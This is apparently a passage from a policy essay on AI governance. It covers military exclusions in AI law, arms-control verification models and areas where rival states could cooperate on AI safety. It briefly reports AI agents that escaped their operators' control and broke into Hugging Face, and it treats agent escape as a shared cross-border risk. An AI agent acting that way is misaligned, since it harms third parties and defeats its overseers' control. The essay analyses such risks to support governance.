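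This exclusion is narrower than the convention's, though its limits are not fully settled. Under the same article, the Act never affects member states' powers over national security, and the word "exclusively" does not limit that reservation. The Act does cover police work and public security, so its reach depends heavily on where national security ends. Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* warns that national security and public security are difficult to tell apart in practice. An agency that tracks terrorists, for instance, could plausibly claim to be protecting either.

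ECNL (2022), a European centre for non-profit law, pointed out that an earlier draft left it unclear whether the Act would cover a product that a company built on its own initiative to sell to armies. The final text excludes such a product if it has no other purpose. ECNL also asked whether peacekeeping and conflict prevention would count as military. The Act has no definition of "military" that would answer this, although the recital extends the exclusion beyond lethal force.

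The Act's military clause excludes AI "systems", whereas a later clause on scientific research excludes "AI systems or AI models". The Act has separate duties for general-purpose models, and on a literal reading the military clause does not remove them. That may be an accident of drafting, but it would be a sensible rule for drafters of a frontier AI agreement to adopt on purpose, since many systems can be built on a single model.

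The Act has been in force since August 2024, and its duties start in stages. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law in force since 27 July, postponed the duties for high-risk systems. They now start on 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and on 2 August 2028 for those built into products, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. The omnibus did not change the wording of the main military exclusion. That exclusion will also affect how the Council of Europe convention works in practice, because the EU has declared that it will apply the convention to private companies through the AI Act.

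### Hard cases

The four tests give different results for five difficult cases. "In" means that the agreement's duties apply. The tests omit the provisos that real treaties add.

| Case | Owner or operator | Purpose | Exclusively military purpose | Type of facility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A company adapts its commercial model for a defence ministry | Company's copy in, ministry's copy out | Civilian use in, defence use out | Original in, ministry-only version out | Depends on where each copy runs |
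| A data centre has civilian and military customers | In if a company owns it | Varies from job to job | In | In or out as a whole |
| A state laboratory builds a military model and later shares it | Out until a civilian body has a copy | Out until civilian use begins | Out until civilian use begins | Out unless the laboratory is a covered site |
| A military system fails and harms civilians | Out | Out | Out | Out unless it ran at a covered site |
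| A government takes over a leading firm | Out | Public products in, military work out | In as long as the models also serve the public | In until the government reclassifies the site |

Military AI systems are already normally adapted from commercial models. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, describe the gap between civilian and military AI as "unusually small". Their list of military systems includes Defense Llama, from the American company Scale AI, and ChatBIT, from researchers linked to China's army. Developers adapted both from Llama, a family of open-weight models that the American company Meta released for general use, so a safety duty on Meta's original training would have reached both rivals' systems. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power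 Jurisdictions* explains that training establishes a model's capabilities and that every system built on the model inherits them. None of these tests would cover changes an army makes afterwards, unless it makes them at a covered site.

A test based on purpose is hard to apply in shared data centres, because someone has to decide what each training run is for, and a military customer will not want to explain. A test based on the whole facility avoids that problem but creates a worse one if a small amount of military work is enough to exempt the building. A government could then keep a large civilian site out of the agreement by placing one defence project in it. Exempting only facilities with an exclusively military purpose would prevent this. Defence ministries would probably respond by moving their classified work to separate buildings, which would cost money but also make the civilian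 sites easier to check.

The AI Act applies to the state laboratory's model only once it enters civilian use. *Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life* (Besliu, 2026) quotes critics who say this is too late. Aljosa Ajanovic of the digital rights group EDRi argued that by then regulators can't fully examine how the developer collected the data, how it trained the model or what it assumed. Besliu also found that no EU institution has the authority to track AI systems funded by the European Defence Fund after their projects end. Emanuele Gambula of the legal research group Lexify replied that military AI does have rules, since procurement and certification standards are in effect mandatory. He is right that these rules exist, but they serve the army's needs, and a civilian regulator may never see the results. If the laboratory shares its model by publishing the weights,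 problems discovered late can't be corrected.

The tests help little when a military system harms civilians, because they depend on the system's owner, purpose or location rather than the damage it does. Suppose an army's cyber agent spreads beyond its target and shuts down hospitals in a third country. The victims might have claims under existing international law, but the AI agreement would not require the responsible government to warn anyone. Of the clauses above, only the aviation rule on due regard directly addresses the danger that excluded systems pose to civilian ones.

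The choice of test matters most when a government takes over an AI laboratory. Under a plain ownership test, the government could remove a leading laboratory from the agreement in a day, including the chatbot it sells to the public. A proviso like MARPOL's would keep the commercial products in. The purpose test is harder to exploit in principle, but governments increasingly describe frontier AI in general as a national security matter, so wording as loose as "related to" national security could cover every large training run. An exclusivity rule is harder to exploit because the government would have to give up the laboratory's civilian customers, and their revenue, before the laboratory's models could leave the agreement.

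### Clauses that limit relabelling

The most valuable rule is that a model with both civilian and military uses gets no exemption. Drafters could take the word "exclusively" from the AI Act and apply it to models as well as systems. The duties should start at training, before the developer knows who all its customers will be. A developer seeking an exemption would then have to show that the model has no civilian customers and does not derive from a model the agreement covers. An army could still adapt a commercial model, but only after the original had gone through the civilian tests. Only a model that a state pays to train from scratch for military use alone would be exempt, and training one is expensive.

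This rule can work only as well as the duties it relies on, and so far those are limited. Among the twenty jurisdictions in the survey, which include neither the United States nor China, only the EU legally requires companies to evaluate the models they develop.

Drafters could also require a declared handover, modelled on paragraph 14 of the nuclear text. A government would announce that a company, data centre or training run was moving to military control, and give the date and the amount of computing power involved. It would not have to say why. The nuclear comparison fits chips better than models. Uranium and chips leave the civilian stock when the military takes them, but when an army takes a model, the company normally keeps a copy. The handover should therefore release only the military copy from the rules.

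The rules also need to cover models that move from military to civilian use. A 1997 convention on spent nuclear fuel and radioactive waste generally excludes military waste, but applies once a state has permanently transferred the waste to an exclusively civilian programme. An AI agreement could go a little further and require the military developer to hand over its training and test records with the model. Otherwise the civilian recipient would be responsible for a system whose history it did not know, which is the problem Ajanovic described.

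A third protection is a duty of care that still applies to the excluded systems. Shipping shows that governments sometimes take such duties seriously. A British defence minister told Parliament that all the ministry's vessels complied with MARPOL, even though the treaty allowed an exemption (Hansard, 2003). American law is more detailed, and *Title 33, §1902* of the US Code requires federal agencies to set standards for their exempt ships and the defence secretary to publish the amounts they discharge each year.

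Navies' reasons for complying may not apply to AI. Warships visit foreign ports, where local pollution rules may be stricter and anyone can see an oil slick, but a model on a classified network avoids that kind of outside scrutiny. An equivalent duty for AI might require a defence ministry, as far as practicable, to test its systems for loss of control and keep them from spreading into civilian networks. Each ministry would judge its own compliance, so the duty would mainly help safety officials who already wanted to run such tests and needed to justify the funding.

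Finally, governments could promise to report serious harm across borders whatever its source, much as many states did for nuclear accidents after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986. The report would cover what the AI system was doing, which networks it had reached and how to stop it. If governments used the same form for every incident, they could send the warning without revealing whether the system was military. This would at least give the hospitals in the earlier example a chance to disconnect in time.

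### Will governments refuse even this?

States may well object to declaring when a civilian model or data centre is handed over to the military, because a rival would learn which ones the army values and roughly when they will be ready. Reporting harm may mean admitting to a secret operation. In 2026 the Pentagon would not accept usage limits from one of its own suppliers, so it is unlikely to welcome questions from Beijing about where its models came from. There is no reason to expect China's military to be more open.

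The negotiating record is discouraging. Babická and Giacomin write that the European Commission lobbied to explicitly exclude systems developed only for security and defence, and cite media reports that the United States, Britain, Japan and Israel wanted the convention to leave out most of the private sector too. These governments were negotiating a human rights treaty largely with friendly governments. The nuclear precedent is also weaker than it looks. Paragraph 14 applies to states that have given up nuclear weapons. The United States and China have never been under it, and accept inspections only at civilian facilities that they choose to list and may later remove from the list. In the first fifty years of the model text, no state completed a paragraph 14 arrangement, so nobody knows how well the procedure works under pressure.

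Some of these clauses would constrain defence ministries more than others. The rule on dual-purpose models requires almost nothing of a ministry, because the company must comply before the ministry receives its copy. Ministries would still resist it if the civilian tests caused long delays. Governments have accepted duties of care in aviation and shipping, probably because the wording leaves them so much discretion. The handover clause is the hardest to get governments to accept, and negotiators might have to settle for a yearly total of the computing power that has moved from civilian to military control, with no sites or models named.

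If governments refuse that too, the agreement could let the other parties ask for consultations whenever a large civilian developer or data centre stops reporting. The government concerned could decline to explain, but it would have to decline openly, and its rivals could then decide whether to keep applying the limits to their own companies.

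## Why checking compliance can threaten security

A government that announces which data centres its army has taken over gives its rivals a list of targets. Similarly, an inspector who confirms that a base holds no banned weapons also sees its layout, guards and permitted weapons. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) calls this problem the transparency–security trade-off and argues that it is the main obstacle to arms control.

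Arms races are expensive, and two rivals could usually reach the same balance of power more cheaply by agreeing to hold back. The usual explanation for why they don't is that each fears the other will cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman find this incomplete, because a government could prove its good faith by letting inspectors go anywhere. A full explanation must also show why governments so often refuse.

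### How much detection a deal needs

Coe and Vaynman answer with a model of two states that are dividing something both want, such as territory or influence. One could arm in secret, and the other is watching for it. Each period has the same steps:

1. The watching state offers a division. Alternatively, it takes costly action, such as war, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own, which ends the bargaining.
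2. The watched state decides whether to admit inspectors, then accepts or rejects the offer. Rejection also leads to conflict.
3. If it accepts, it secretly chooses whether to try to arm. An attempt costs money and may fail.
4. If the attempt succeeds, everyone can see it, and the watched state can demand a larger share from then on. If it fails, the watching state may still detect it.

In a deal, the watched state promises not to arm, and the watching state gives it a larger share in return. The deal ends if the watching state detects an attempt. Such a deal is possible without inspections if, and only if:

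δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ(W − V)

- δ is the weight a state puts on the next period compared with the current one. It is less than 1.
- λ is the chance that one period's attempt to arm succeeds.
- τ is the chance that the watching state detects an attempt that fails. Without inspections, this depends on spies, satellites and intercepted messages.
- S is the surplus from a deal: everything the two states could share in peace, minus what each would get if the deal collapsed.
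- k is the cost of one attempt.
- W is what the watched state would get once it had armed.
- V is what the watched state would get if the deal collapsed before it had armed.

The left side is the most the watching state can threaten to take away, multiplied by the chance that the cheating is detected. The right side is the temptation to cheat, which is the expected gain from arming minus the cost of trying.

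Suppose, as an invented example, that the two states share a total of 1 in each period and δ is 0.9, so the whole stream of periods is worth 10. An arms race would leave the watching state with 8 and the watched state with 1. A deal would save the remaining 1, so S is 1. If the watched state managed to arm, it would get 5, so W − V is 4. An attempt to arm reduces its payoff by 0.05 and has a 10 percent chance of success. The temptation is then −0.05 + 0.9 × 0.1 × 4, or 0.31. The left side is 0.09 + 0.81τ, so τ must be at least about 0.27.

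A deal can therefore hold even if the watching state misses nearly three in four failed attempts. But if the chance of success in each period doubles to 20 percent, τ must be at least 0.68, which makes agreements harder to sustain for a technology that moves as fast as AI.

### When inspections reveal too much

If spies and satellites can't detect enough, the watched state can admit inspectors. Coe and Vaynman prove that if inspectors learned nothing of military value beyond whether the state was complying, a deal would always be possible, even if inspections were imperfect and however strong the temptation to cheat. In practice, inspectors usually learn other things of military value, and the watching state may be tempted to use that information.

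Let A stand for what the watching state would get from a conflict in which it used its inspectors' knowledge. A deal with inspections must still meet the detection condition, with its values adjusted for the leak. It must also meet this one:

1 + δA − k + δ[λW + (1 − λ)V] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

The 1 is the value of the current period, before either state can break away. The rest of the left side is what the watching state would get by exploiting the inspections, plus what the watched state would get by expelling the inspectors and trying to arm. The right side is the total value the two states can divide. If the left side is larger, no division can keep both states in the deal.

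In the example, an arms race was worth 8 to the watching state. If inspections raise that value above about 8.66, the deal becomes impossible, and closer inspection would make matters worse. Suppose instead that a smaller leak raised the watching state's value to 8.5 and cut the watched state's from 1 to 0.6. The deal would still be possible, but the required τ would rise from 0.27 to about 0.36, because an arms race would be worth more to the watching state and it would offer less for compliance.

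How much secret information inspections reveal depends partly on what the agreement limits and what else is at the site. Limits on small items that many sites can produce quickly require intrusive searches. Coe and Vaynman compare a country with a free press, where civilian firms own the relevant sites, with one where the military owns them and the government conceals much of public life. Inspections would do far more damage to the secretive country's security. In Coe and Vaynman's online appendix, both states can arm and inspect, and a severe trade-off between checking compliance and protecting security for either one is enough to prevent a deal. An agreement between the United States and China would have to be safe enough for the more secretive of the two.

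In the model, each state is a single actor that knows what it is doing. This assumption fits a weapons programme better than frontier AI, where a company might break the rules without its government knowing. In that case, the government might welcome better monitoring of its own firms, even if it would not want to share the results.

### Iraq, battleships and missiles

Coe and Vaynman argue that in Iraq, one of three very different cases they examine, the trade-off between checking compliance and protecting security prevented a deal that would have left both Iraq and the United States better off. Saddam Hussein's government had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed UN inspectors, mostly at presidential palaces and sites of the Special Security Office. Inspectors needed access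 to that office because it was responsible for hiding the weapons programmes, but it also protected Saddam, whom the United States was trying to overthrow. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence that Iraq had weapons to hide, and the United States invaded in 2003.

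Iraq is an extreme case, since few governments face inspectors whose sponsor is plotting against them. But the American mistake could easily happen elsewhere, because a laboratory that turns inspectors away may be breaking the rules or may have unrelated secrets to protect.

Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit large warships but not armies or air forces. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty expected to hear about any new one. The Washington and London naval treaties therefore needed no inspections, and they restrained competition in large warships until the mid-1930s. Aircraft were harder to limit because factories could switch quickly from civilian to military models. Inspections could have worked, since the Allies had already used them in defeated Germany. But Britain would not accept them at home because its stocks of war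 material were dangerously low, and it feared that France would discover how little a British promise of protection was worth.

During the Cold War, the superpowers sometimes eased the trade-off. In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections for a ban on intermediate-range missiles, which were small and mobile enough to escape detection by satellites. The Soviet Union refused. American officials then realised they could not accept their own proposal either, because Soviet inspectors might learn about stealth technology and radar. Coe and Vaynman report that critics called it the "Fruit Loops" proposal because it would have let Soviet inspectors into a breakfast cereal factory.

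The solution was much narrower. One Soviet factory made both a banned missile and a permitted one, whose first stages were identical. American engineers designed a radiation sensor at the factory gate to measure the second stage through the closed canister, so inspectors could tell the missiles apart without learning much else. Soviet political leaders, meanwhile, concluded that their generals were mainly trying to hide disorganisation. The head of the General Staff had objected that inspectors of Soviet forces in Europe would "see all that shame", and the politicians outvoted him. The two countries signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in December 1987.

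The arms races in these three settings account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. This shows that the cases are important, but not how much of the spending the trade-off caused. States often had other motives too. For example, when the Soviet Union rejected inspections for a proposed missile freeze in 1964, it was also avoiding a freeze that would lock in its disadvantage in number of missiles.

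### Why some technologies are harder to inspect

Almost any technology has both civilian and military uses, yet states have managed to limit only some of them. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) attributes the difference to two properties of the technology.

Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military use of a technology from civilian use. It depends on what the technology looks like, how developers make it, how armed forces deploy it, and how quickly someone could convert a civilian version to military use. A warship's guns and armour distinguish it from a cargo ship, but a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. When the uses are hard to tell apart, inspectors have to look more closely.

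Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use a technology. It tends to be high when the technology is cheap and has many applications. When integration is high, inspectors who check one use also learn about others. Nuclear technology is important but has low integration, because it has few uses and is usually kept separate from other activities. An inspector at a reactor therefore learns little about a country's tanks or aircraft.

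Vaynman and Volpe compiled a data set of 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or to carry weapons. Some changed over time, which gives 29 episodes in all:

| Type of technology | Episodes | Examples | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish, narrow use | 2 | Long-range missiles since 1970, early satellites | Agreements formed with few difficulties over monitoring |
| Hard to distinguish, narrow use | 6 | Nuclear technology, chemical weapons | Some agreements formed, often with intrusive inspections |
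| Easy to distinguish, wide use | 16 | Warships, aircraft, artillery | Many agreements formed, with limited inspections or none |
| Hard to distinguish, wide use | 5 | Cyber weapons, drones, space technology since 1970 | Agreements almost never formed |

They call the last combination the "dead zone". Governments in this zone need close inspection to detect cheating, but it also reveals too much other information. The only agreement they found there is the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which they consider flawed because of its major verification problems.

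Space technology shows how a technology can enter the dead zone. In the 1960s, satellites had few uses, and American intelligence could identify their purposes. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit without providing for inspections. During the 1970s, spacecraft became more versatile, and one that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. Between 1978 and 1989, three rounds of talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed. The Soviet Union wanted the ban to cover the US Space Shuttle, which the Americans considered civilian, and the Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that inspections could expose sensitive information about both military and civilian systems.

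Poor relations between the superpowers also contributed to those failures, and Vaynman and Volpe do not claim that technology decides everything. Their dead zone contains only five cases, which they classified themselves, so the pattern is only suggestive.

The two studies also disagree somewhat about why American–Soviet missile talks succeeded in the early 1970s after failing in 1964. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe argue that the missiles themselves had become easier to recognise. In the early 1960s, civilian and military rockets used the same boosters and launch sites. A decade later, military missiles were in underground silos, while civilian rockets had grown larger and still used well-known launch pads. Better satellites and more recognisable missiles probably both helped. Designers of an AI agreement could therefore try to improve their means of observation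 and also make military and civilian work look more different, for instance by requiring separate buildings.

### Is AI in the dead zone?

Vaynman and Volpe think checking compliance with limits on military AI can threaten security. They expect military AI to look much like civilian AI, with any sign of its purpose hidden in the code. An inspector would need access to a system's inner workings to tell the difference. Because so many weapons and products would use AI, governments would fear that even limited access could reveal something about all of them. Vaynman and Volpe conclude that attempts to control military AI will face "insurmountable challenges", even once its effects are better understood.

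Their data set supports this forecast only indirectly. It excludes technologies that merely improve other weapons, such as microprocessors and communications, and they describe AI as a similar technology. Most of the excluded technologies would also have fallen in the dead zone, and no agreement limits them, but the two authors point out that states had little to gain from limiting them. Governments may have much more to gain from limiting frontier AI.

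The forecast also concerns controls on military AI, which a civilian agreement does not attempt. If every model a company trains must pass the same tests, an inspector only needs to establish that a company trained the model, and doesn't need to know whether a customer will use it for logistics or targeting. This avoids much of the problem of distinguishability, although the problem returns whenever a government claims that a project is military.

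For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest managing what states do with a technology instead of trying to limit what they have. Other governments can often see the effects of an action without inspecting the technology behind it, but they can respond only after the damage is done.

### Promises about conduct and promises about capability

A civilian AI agreement could contain two kinds of promise. A promise about conduct sets rules for developers, who might have to test models before release, report accidents, or protect model weights against theft. A promise about capability limits how powerful a country's AI may become, for example by capping the computing power used in any training run.

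Inspectors who stay out of military sites learn fewer military secrets, so the watching state has less to exploit. But they also cannot see what happens at those sites, which can lower the chance of detecting a breach. How much this matters depends on what the states have promised.

Suppose two countries agree to cap all training, and inspectors have a 60 percent chance of detecting a breach at a civilian data centre. Inspectors cannot enter military data centres, where foreign spies would have only a 10 percent chance of detecting a breach. A government that wanted to cheat would use a military site, so the relevant value of τ is 0.1, well below the 0.27 needed in the example. More inspectors at civilian sites would not help. The countries could cap only civilian training, but each would still have to worry about the other's military models, which were a large part of the reason for wanting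 a cap.

By contrast, nothing that happens at a military site can break a promise to test commercial models. Cheating is also less tempting, because skipping a safety test may save a company a few weeks but would rarely change the balance of power between two countries. In the example, if W − V fell below about 0.56, a country would expect to lose more than it gained by trying to cheat, and the agreement would need no monitoring.

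Coe and Vaynman set aside cases where a state has no temptation to arm, because such a state needs no deal. Safety agreements can still be useful when the temptation is small. Two governments may both want warning of accidents but lack a common reporting form, a contact point or a law that makes companies report. An agreement could supply these even if neither government feared deliberate cheating.

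The military exclusion should therefore help most with promises about conduct and least with limits on total capability. This division may be less neat than it sounds, for several reasons.

Safety rules can become capability limits if they are strict enough. Requiring a two-week test regulates conduct, but requiring companies to withhold any model that fails it could delay a country's best model for a year. The government would then have a strong reason to cheat or to move the project into the military. Negotiators could begin with tests whose results companies must report but which do not automatically block a release, although these would do less to keep a dangerous model off the market.

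Conduct can also be hard to observe. Outsiders can try a model once it is public, and they may notice an accident that spreads across borders, but they cannot easily tell whether a company ran its tests honestly or concealed a failure inside its own network. Vaynman and Volpe's advice to watch for the effects of actions works poorly here, because testing is meant to prevent those effects. Checking a promise about internal testing might still require inspectors, or at least a national regulator that other governments trust.

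Some capability limits, however, may still work if an agreement excludes military uses. Coe and Vaynman point to the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but none at the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested high explosives. Access to those bases would have given the United States valuable targeting information. Coe and Vaynman argue that critics who wanted complete transparency may have been asking for a deal that Iran could never have accepted.

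The arrangement made sense because a bomb needs fissile material, and the plants that produce it are usually large, few and slow. If inspectors could watch those plants, they had less need to visit the bases. An AI cap could use the same approach only if armed forces had to pass through some stage that inspectors could see to train large models. Whether chips or data centres provide such a stage is partly a technical question.

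A much broader ban would also avoid the problem. Coe and Vaynman note that the interwar powers could, in theory, have banned all motor vehicles, civilian and military. Nobody would have had to distinguish a lorry from a military vehicle, and violations would have been easy to spot, but the economic cost would have been enormous. MIRI's draft treaty would take a similar approach to AI by limiting all large training runs, which reduces the need to examine what each one is for.

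### Civilian laboratories hold secrets too

The most serious objection to this use of the exclusion is that it may protect fewer secrets than it appears to. Vaynman and Volpe give the example of inspectors visiting a civilian factory to confirm that it is not secretly making armed drones. The inspectors would also learn how quickly the country could expand military production in a war, and which factories an enemy should bomb. They might also pick up trade secrets about power systems, which a rival could use to strengthen its own industry and eventually its army.

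These problems are severe for frontier AI. A leading laboratory's training methods are commercially valuable, and a rival that copied them could build stronger military systems as well as better chatbots. If the Pentagon relied on a commercial model, a detailed safety report showing how to make that model misbehave would also help a foreign army. Excluding military buildings from inspections does not protect this kind of information.

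Earlier inspection agreements have had to deal with risks to commercial secrets. In 1967, West German officials feared that the Soviet Union would use international nuclear inspectors for industrial espionage. They accepted inspections partly because showing Moscow that West Germany was not building a bomb reduced the danger of an attack. During the negotiations on the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention, chemical companies pressed for limits on inspections to protect their trade secrets. Vaynman and Volpe classify the technology in both cases as having few military uses, so these cases are imperfect guides to AI, which armed forces are adopting for many purposes.

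A neutral inspectorate could reduce the risk by reporting only whether a country had complied. Coe and Vaynman agree that this would remove the trade-off in principle, but both sides would have to trust the inspectors to keep secrets and to report cheating. The CIA's infiltration of the inspection teams in Iraq gives governments good reason to hesitate. The certification body that Trager and colleagues propose would require somewhat less trust, because its officials could spend more of their time with regulators than in laboratories. However, they would depend on those regulators to be honest and competent.

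The INF gate sensor suggests a better approach than choosing between open and closed sites. Negotiators first decided what they needed to know, then found a way to learn little else. For a promise to test models, inspectors might confirm that a company ran an agreed test on a particular model and stopped the release if the model failed. They would not need the model's weights or training code. A check this narrow could only verify a specific promise, not a general one to develop AI "safely".

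These objections weaken the case for a civilian agreement but do not defeat it. Excluding military uses still keeps inspectors away from targeting systems, war plans and classified data, which governments guard most closely. But it does little to protect the laboratories that train the models, so even checks on promises about conduct will need to be light or carefully designed.

### When rivals accept light checks

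In *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), Vaynman, who advised the US State Department on arms control from 2022 to 2024, asks when adversaries choose light monitoring and when they insist on more. Vaynman counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, only somewhat more than the number of wars between states. The count includes weapons limits and measures for notification and accident prevention, so it can cover a hotline or an exchange of reports as well as a missile treaty.

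The book's main argument is that uncertainty can help. When a government is confident that a rival will cooperate, it can rely on an informal understanding. When it is confident that the rival will cheat, it signs nothing. A change of leader or widespread unrest in the rival country can make either kind of government less sure of itself, and an agreement then becomes more likely. Vaynman describes two routes:

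- Hedging starts from fairly good relations. Governments that used to rely on informal cooperation write it down and add light monitoring, such as an exchange of reports, in case the other side changes course.
- Risking starts from hostility. A government that expected cheating begins to think that cooperation might be possible, but it still demands intrusive monitoring.

The INF Treaty is Vaynman's main example of risking. Mikhail Gorbachev's rise made American officials less certain about Soviet intentions, though many remained suspicious. The Lahore Declaration, which India and Pakistan signed in 1999, is an example of hedging. Vaynman links it to changes of leadership in both countries after a modest thaw in their relations. The two countries fought over Kargil within months of signing it.

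Vaynman's 2014 dissertation, on which the book builds, goes beyond these cases, using data on agreements between adversaries from 1816 to 2007. Leadership changes and public unrest both made an agreement more likely, after controlling for other influences. Their effect on monitoring depended on how the two states had got along beforehand.

For the United States and China, this suggests that light monitoring will be acceptable only where neither expects the other to gain much by cheating. Accident reporting could qualify, since both governments say they want to prevent AI accidents, and the September channel could turn that shared interest into a written routine. But Vaynman's theory is about the general relationship between two states, so it does not directly predict that rivals will hedge on one subject while competing on most others.

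A cap on frontier training would be much more like the INF case. Each government would expect the other to look for ways around it and would probably demand inspections that reached military sites. Negotiators who had excluded those sites at the start would then have to reopen the question. They would have a better chance of success if someone had already designed an AI equivalent of the sensor at the factory gate.

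## Which safety risks rivals can work on together

If rivals will accept only light checks, their agreement should start with shared risks, which neither side would gain from allowing. A shared risk here means a harm that crosses borders, that neither side wants, and that neither can prevent alone.

Each condition rules out some risks. A biased hiring tool mostly harms people in the country that uses it, so that country's government can deal with it alone. The copying of AI models crosses borders, but one side gains from it and the other loses. In September, three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of training their models on the output of American ones, and China called the charge "groundless" (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). An asteroid heading for Earth threatens everyone, but a single country with a good enough rocket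 could deflect it.

AI agents that escape their operators' control meet all three conditions. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July attacked a platform that developers in many countries use, and neither the US nor the Chinese government had anything to gain from the attack. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University in Beijing told Lim and Kok that an alert system for such incidents would require the two governments to acknowledge "shared vulnerabilities", but not to trust each other first.

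### Whose effort counts

Some benefits reach every country once somebody has provided them, whether or not that country helped. Economists call these global public goods. Barrett (2007), in *Why Cooperate?*, uses examples such as asteroid defence, polio eradication and climate policy to show that countries' reasons for contributing differ from one good to another. Barrett distinguishes three types by whose effort matters:

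- A weakest-link good depends on the states that contribute the least. Polio can spread again from the last country that has it.
- An aggregate-effort good depends on what all states do together, as with cutting greenhouse gas emissions.
- A single-best-effort good needs only one capable state or a small group, as with deflecting an asteroid.

Preventing agents from escaping is mostly a weakest-link problem. Suppose ten developers each have a 1 percent chance per year of letting a dangerous agent escape. The chance of at least one escape is about 10 percent. If nine of them halve their risk but the tenth becomes careless and its risk rises to 10 percent, the overall chance rises to about 14 percent. The careless developer could be in either country. Only five of ten leading Chinese developers published safety test results with any release over the past year, according to figures from the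 research group Concordia AI cited in The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China*, while the agents that attacked Hugging Face came from an American company.

The risk of AI-assisted bioweapons depends even more on whichever capable model has the weakest safeguards, because someone who wanted help making a pathogen would look for that model. Strict American rules would therefore do little good if an equally capable Chinese model had no safeguards, and vice versa. An open-weight model would make this worse, because its developer could not withdraw it after release.

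Criminal hacking is closer to an aggregate-effort problem. Total harm falls whenever police arrest a gang or a company repairs a security flaw, even if other countries do less. But a government may not mind criminals who attack only its rival, so hacking is a shared risk only when both sides have victims.

Safety research can advance without an agreement, because one laboratory could discover a reliable way to detect deception by AI systems and publish it for everyone. But the benefits depend on the least careful developers adopting the method, so a leading country has a selfish reason to share safety methods with its rivals.

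### When cooperation is itself dangerous

The trouble is that some safety methods also help a rival in other ways. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, judge proposed joint work by four dangers:

- It may advance AI capability everywhere. Developers often train models on human ratings of their answers, which makes the models better behaved but also more useful.
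- It may help the rival more. A country that is ahead could lose part of its lead by sharing results, staff or computers.
- It may expose other secrets. To study how AI could attack a country's digital networks, researchers may need to know where those networks are weak.
- It may open a way to do harm. A partner could hide a backdoor, or secret means of access, in software that both sides will use.

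They apply this test to four areas of work and rate each danger as follows:

| Area | Advances capability everywhere | Helps the rival more | Exposes other secrets | Opens a way to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification research | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
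| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Verification research studies ways to confirm a claim about an AI system, such as how much computing power a training run used. It suits cooperation between rivals because the two sides can agree in advance on what to confirm, and confirming a known fact teaches a rival little. The main worries are that designers may have to reveal how their chips work, and that one side may build a flaw into the verification tools so it can fake compliance later. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in the open and paying outsiders to find such flaws.

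Protocols are written procedures, such as a common definition of an AI incident or a standard for protecting model weights from theft. They are the most suitable area for cooperation between rivals because they mostly record what both sides already know. However, governments and companies sometimes use standards to favour their own industries, and political bargaining can make the text less scientific.

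Infrastructure covers shared computers and software. A chip cluster used for safety research can also train a dangerous model, although a partner is more likely to notice misuse on a shared cluster than on a private one. Testing software is less sensitive than the computers, and the British and Singaporean governments' safety bodies have already made their software available for international testing.

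Evaluations measure what a model can do or tends to do. To find the upper limit of a model's ability, testers need techniques that bring out its best performance, and developers can use the same techniques to improve their products. The instruction to "think step by step" raised language models' scores on many tasks, and some developers later built it into their systems.

These ratings are the expert judgement of 22 researchers, including Trager and Bengio, who drew on examples and earlier literature but did not measure how often joint projects had leaked anything. They rated only the dangers and left the benefits for later work. This makes protocols look better, because an agreement that only records common knowledge is bound to be safe but may not change much. The ratings are most useful for identifying which part of a project needs protection.

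*How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), a commentary from the American research organisation RAND, reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. It recommends starting with subjects such as risk management and incident reporting, because sharing technical research could help China build better models. Even research into how models work internally has occasionally inspired more efficient designs. Chinese researchers would probably make many of the same discoveries anyway, but RAND argues that a few months' lead could still matter if progress speeds up.

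### Locks for nuclear weapons

A permissive action link is a lock that prevents anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. In the early 1960s the United States shared basic designs for these locks with the Soviet Union. An accidental or unauthorised Soviet launch would have endangered Americans too, so preventing one was a weakest-link problem. Bucknall and colleagues note that the early locks were simple enough for American experts to explain without revealing sensitive information about the weapons.

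The United States shared less with Pakistan. Some American officials feared that better locks would encourage Pakistan to keep its nuclear weapons at higher readiness, which could increase the overall danger. RAND sees the same problem in AI, since China's military might put models into weapons sooner if they were easier to control. This is plausible, but it is a reason not to share only if the extra use would do more harm than the extra safety would prevent. That seems more likely for a tool that makes models reliable in battle than for one that stops them from escaping onto other people's computers.

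RAND also credits earlier contact between American and Soviet experts with making the exchange possible. The lack of such contact hindered sharing with China and Pakistan, even where circumstances favoured it. Discussions among AI researchers may therefore be worthwhile before their governments have an agreement to sign.

### Smallpox

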